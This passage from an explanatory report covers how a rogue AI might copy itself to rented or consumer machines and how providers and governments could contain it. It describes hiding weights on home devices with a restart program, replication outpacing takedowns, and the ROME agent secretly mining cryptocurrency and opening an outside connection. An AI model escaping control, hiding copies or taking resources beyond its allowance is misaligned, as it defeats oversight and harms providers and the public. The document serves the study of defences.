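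He expects few incidents that would require shutting down two or three data centres. If shutting down one isn't enough, the system has probably spread, and responders would need a much larger response.

Gruetzemacher admits that Class 1 assumes the system runs on infrastructure the authorities can reach. A capable adversary might have moved to consumer devices or other computers that the authorities can't easily target. The assumption would also fail for an AI running on machines that a helper had bought, at least until someone located them.

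His rule for choosing a class is harder to defend. He suggests that a response should become available when the damage to society exceeds roughly the damage that the response itself would cause. But a system in its self-exfiltration window may have done very little harm, and the window would pass if officials waited for the damage to mount before closing several cloud regions. They would do better to compare the damage from acting with the harm they expect from the system, although expected harm is easier to dispute than harm that has already happened.

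He treats accidental losses of control separately, such as a group of agents that drive one another into a harmful loop faster than people can react. Nothing in the loop is trying to survive, so breaking it is usually enough. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for these cases, like those that pause stock trading. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

### Containing a system and removing it

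Suspending an account stops only one copy of an AI system, and restoring the account could start that copy again. Deleting the data removes that copy but not any others.

Gruetzemacher gives an extreme example of a system that people have contained but not removed. Before responders act, the system hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when reports suggest the emergency is over. Like any large model spread over home computers, the system would run very slowly, but it would only need to run long enough to reach a proper server. The system would also need access to all those devices beforehand, which would take long planning and considerable hacking skill.

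He discusses three ways to stop the rogue system for good. The first, which he takes from the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer, is to build an AI to hunt it down. That AI would probably need as much freedom as its target, so it could be dangerous too. The second is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely. The third and most certain is to replace all the affected computers and networks, which he thinks governments are unlikely to do unless the damage has come close to threatening humanity's existence.

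In the more ordinary case of an agent on one or two rented servers, the provider can check its logs for signs that the agent was copied elsewhere. If they show that no large file left the account before the suspension, the weights are probably nowhere else. Deleting the account immediately would destroy that evidence, so the provider should copy the logs first.

### How close AI systems are to renting their own machines

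The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, a set of 20 tests in four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute, and staying there. Some tests ask a model to buy machines from a cloud provider or to pass a financial service's identity checks.

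The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining compute and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. UK AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

The tests are simpler than real-world replication. UK AISI uses simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible, and it tests each skill separately. It argues that a model probably can't replicate by itself if it can't do all of these tasks, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all could replicate. The results are therefore reassuring only while models are failing, and they become less reassuring every year.

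If a 60% score meant a 60% chance at each of four steps, a model would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Ten independent attempts would give it a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts wouldn't be independent, because the same model tends to fail in the same way, and a failed attempt might alert somebody.

These results are also more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since summer 2025. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had to do things at least as hard as some of the RepliBench tasks. AISI's finding that models were weak at replicating should be read as describing the models of 2025.

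### Agents that have obtained money or machines

Agents have already rented computers, though the known case involved an agent using its operator's account. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026 someone told an agent to scan a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large AWS servers for work that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done, and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours. The operator asked the hobbyists' community for donations to pay it, and AWS later cut the bill to $1,894.

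This agent wasn't trying to escape. It could rent the servers because its operator had given it direct access to the account, with no spending limit and no requirement that a person approve purchases. Any identity check AWS had made was on the operator. AWS could have stopped the agent by closing that one account, which puts this case in the third stage of the table.

Researchers at a laboratory linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, built an AI agent called ROME to carry out tasks with software tools. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME used accelerator chips meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The researchers hadn't told it to do either, and neither helped with its assigned task. They attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training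 that rewards a model for successful actions.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the researchers' servers. This is encouraging for cloud providers because the firewall caught an agent misusing machines without an outside complaint. But cryptocurrency mining produces distinctive network traffic, which providers were looking for long before AI agents existed. An agent that used the same accelerators to run another copy of itself would look more like an ordinary customer.

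The chatbot Truth Terminal manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and a project called Spore.fun lets AI agents reproduce and compete. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count both as partial steps towards agents that support themselves. Most such agents earn money by issuing joke cryptocurrencies, so a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

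The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists attempts to get resources without permission among seven warning signs, which also include deception and resistance to shutdown (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). Its report, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, also reports that models in studies have copied their weights to outside servers. Its warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of the signs, to 5, where control has fundamentally failed.

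ROME fits level 1, which covers behaviour seen only in research settings. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to place because it began in a test, which suggests level 1, but harmed a real company, and measurable harm is one of the signs of level 4. Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues published their scale five months before the break-in. Agents that leave the test will be hard to classify on a scale that separates research from real use.

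### Whether an agent could pay its own way

An agent that wants to keep an outside account has to pay for it. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At the lowest, a person supplies the agent's accounts, computers and money. At the next, the agent earns enough to cover its costs, which they write as:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

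Their evidence that agents can do this is thin. They cite a developer who reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a company that claims its model can run an agent for about a dollar an hour. At that price, running continuously for a week costs $168, so the blog-writing agent could pay for the model and have about $32 left for everything else.

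The company that runs the model could still refuse the agent's key. To run its own large model, the agent would need a server with eight accelerators. At $2 an hour each, that would cost $2,688 a week, more than 13 times what it earned. Paying a company to run the model is cheaper but lets that company cut the agent off, although the agent could switch if other companies sold the same model.

Honest work may not pay enough for now. Qu and colleagues cite a benchmark of freelance projects in which a leading agent completed 2.5% to an acceptable standard in 2025, though newer agents would presumably do better. Fraud could also pay much more than writing blog posts. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded only for earning money might drift towards fraud, even if its developer never intended that.

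A self-funded agent still runs on a particular host, and whoever controls that host can stop it, however much money the agent has.

### When replacement outruns takedown

An agent at the third level rents new machines, copies itself to them and treats each one as disposable. Qu and colleagues say it becomes hard to remove when it starts new copies faster than others can take them down. An agent at the fourth level also changes its methods to get around countermeasures.

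If both rates stay constant, the number of copies after t days is:

copies = starting copies × e^((s − d) × t)

Here s is the number of new copies each copy starts per day, and d is the share of copies that providers take down per day. For example, if 100 copies each start a new one every ten days on average, s is 0.1.

| Takedown rate per day | Net change per day | Copies after about three months |
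|---|---|---|
| 15% | −5% | 1 |
| 10% | 0 | 100 |
| 5% | +5% | 10,000 |

Small differences in the takedown rate decide the outcome, so a chip supply halt can help modestly by leaving fewer accelerators to rent, which lowers s. The 10,000 copies in the last row would need 80,000 accelerators, or about 40% of the short-term rental supply estimated earlier, so the agent's growth would slow well before that point. A joint cutoff by many providers raises d sharply for a day, which may be enough to eliminate the remaining copies if there are still few of them.

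Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud providers and governments affects how common such agents are but can't prevent them from existing. That is probably true, since one careless host is enough to keep an agent running. But an agent with two servers can do much less than one with thousands, so limiting the number of servers is still very useful. The paper recommends measures that would help, such as watching for unusual patterns of automated renting and requiring some services to check that customers are human.

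They also describe how a developer could keep control of its agents by having all the copies share one wallet, which the developer could empty to stop them from paying for anything. This wouldn't work on copies with their own wallets. A cryptocurrency network can't disable a wallet, so authorities would have to work through the companies that accept the money.

### Who owns the machines, in law

An AI system can't legally buy a server in most places because the law doesn't recognise it as a person or a company, so someone else has to be named on the invoice and the lease. Qu and colleagues note that courts look to the people behind the software. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case over a teenager's suicide continue against the developers of a chatbot.

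This makes the fifth stage easier to deal with than it first appears. A court can issue an order to the named owner, and police can seize the machines. An AI that relies on a helper can lose its computers if the helper gets frightened, changes his mind or talks to the police. It could instead hire people who don't know whom they are working for, and at least one website already lets AI agents pay people for physical tasks. These people would be less likely to expose the AI but would also have less reason to protect it.

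In practice, control matters more than ownership until somebody intervenes. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend its contents, regardless of who legally owns them. If an agent's developer has died or lost interest, investigators may find machines that are running and paid for, but that nobody is legally responsible for.

Qu and colleagues consider giving self-supporting agents a limited legal status, like a company's. An agent could then be sued, fined or required to carry insurance. They warn that people might use such agents to avoid blame for harm, so they would also keep the developers and anyone who profits liable.

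An AI agent with its own legal registration could pass an identity check honestly and open cloud accounts in its own name, which would make it easier to find and ban. It could also lawfully buy its own hardware, which a government would need legal grounds to take away. Agents trying to hide wouldn't register, so legal status would mainly affect the agents that least need stopping.

### Sites with their own spares, and chip factories

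A small site doesn't need robots to make repairs. At a 9% annual failure rate, about six of the 64 accelerators in the earlier example would fail each year, so 30 spares would last around five years. At $50,000 per chip, the price implied by the Chinese appliance company's order, all 94 would cost $4.7 million, about as much as renting 64 accelerators for four years. A company with one competent technician could run such a site, and many probably already do.

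An AI system doing this without people remains a remote prospect. It would need robots able to replace parts in a data centre, and somebody would have to build, deliver and repair the robots. No documented case comes close. To keep it that way, Gruetzemacher proposes building robots that stop unless they regularly receive a coded permission from computers that people control, and requiring power stations to have a physical shutdown that no hacker can override.

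AI control of chip production is even further away. Barnett and colleagues point out that chip factories are expensive, large and fragile. An AI that took over TSMC would still need memory from three other companies and constant help from ASML's engineers. Those suppliers could refuse. Chinese factories are expected to lose yield within 12 to 18 months of losing ASML's maintenance, which suggests how soon a refusal might affect production.

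The argument that these stages are remote is stronger for an AI that seizes a factory than for what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", in which people depend on AI systems more each year and gradually lose the skills to manage without them. If chip makers let AI systems schedule production, diagnose faults and order supplies, no system would have to take anything over. The owners would keep their legal rights and could still order a halt, but they might no longer have enough engineers who knew how to carry it out.
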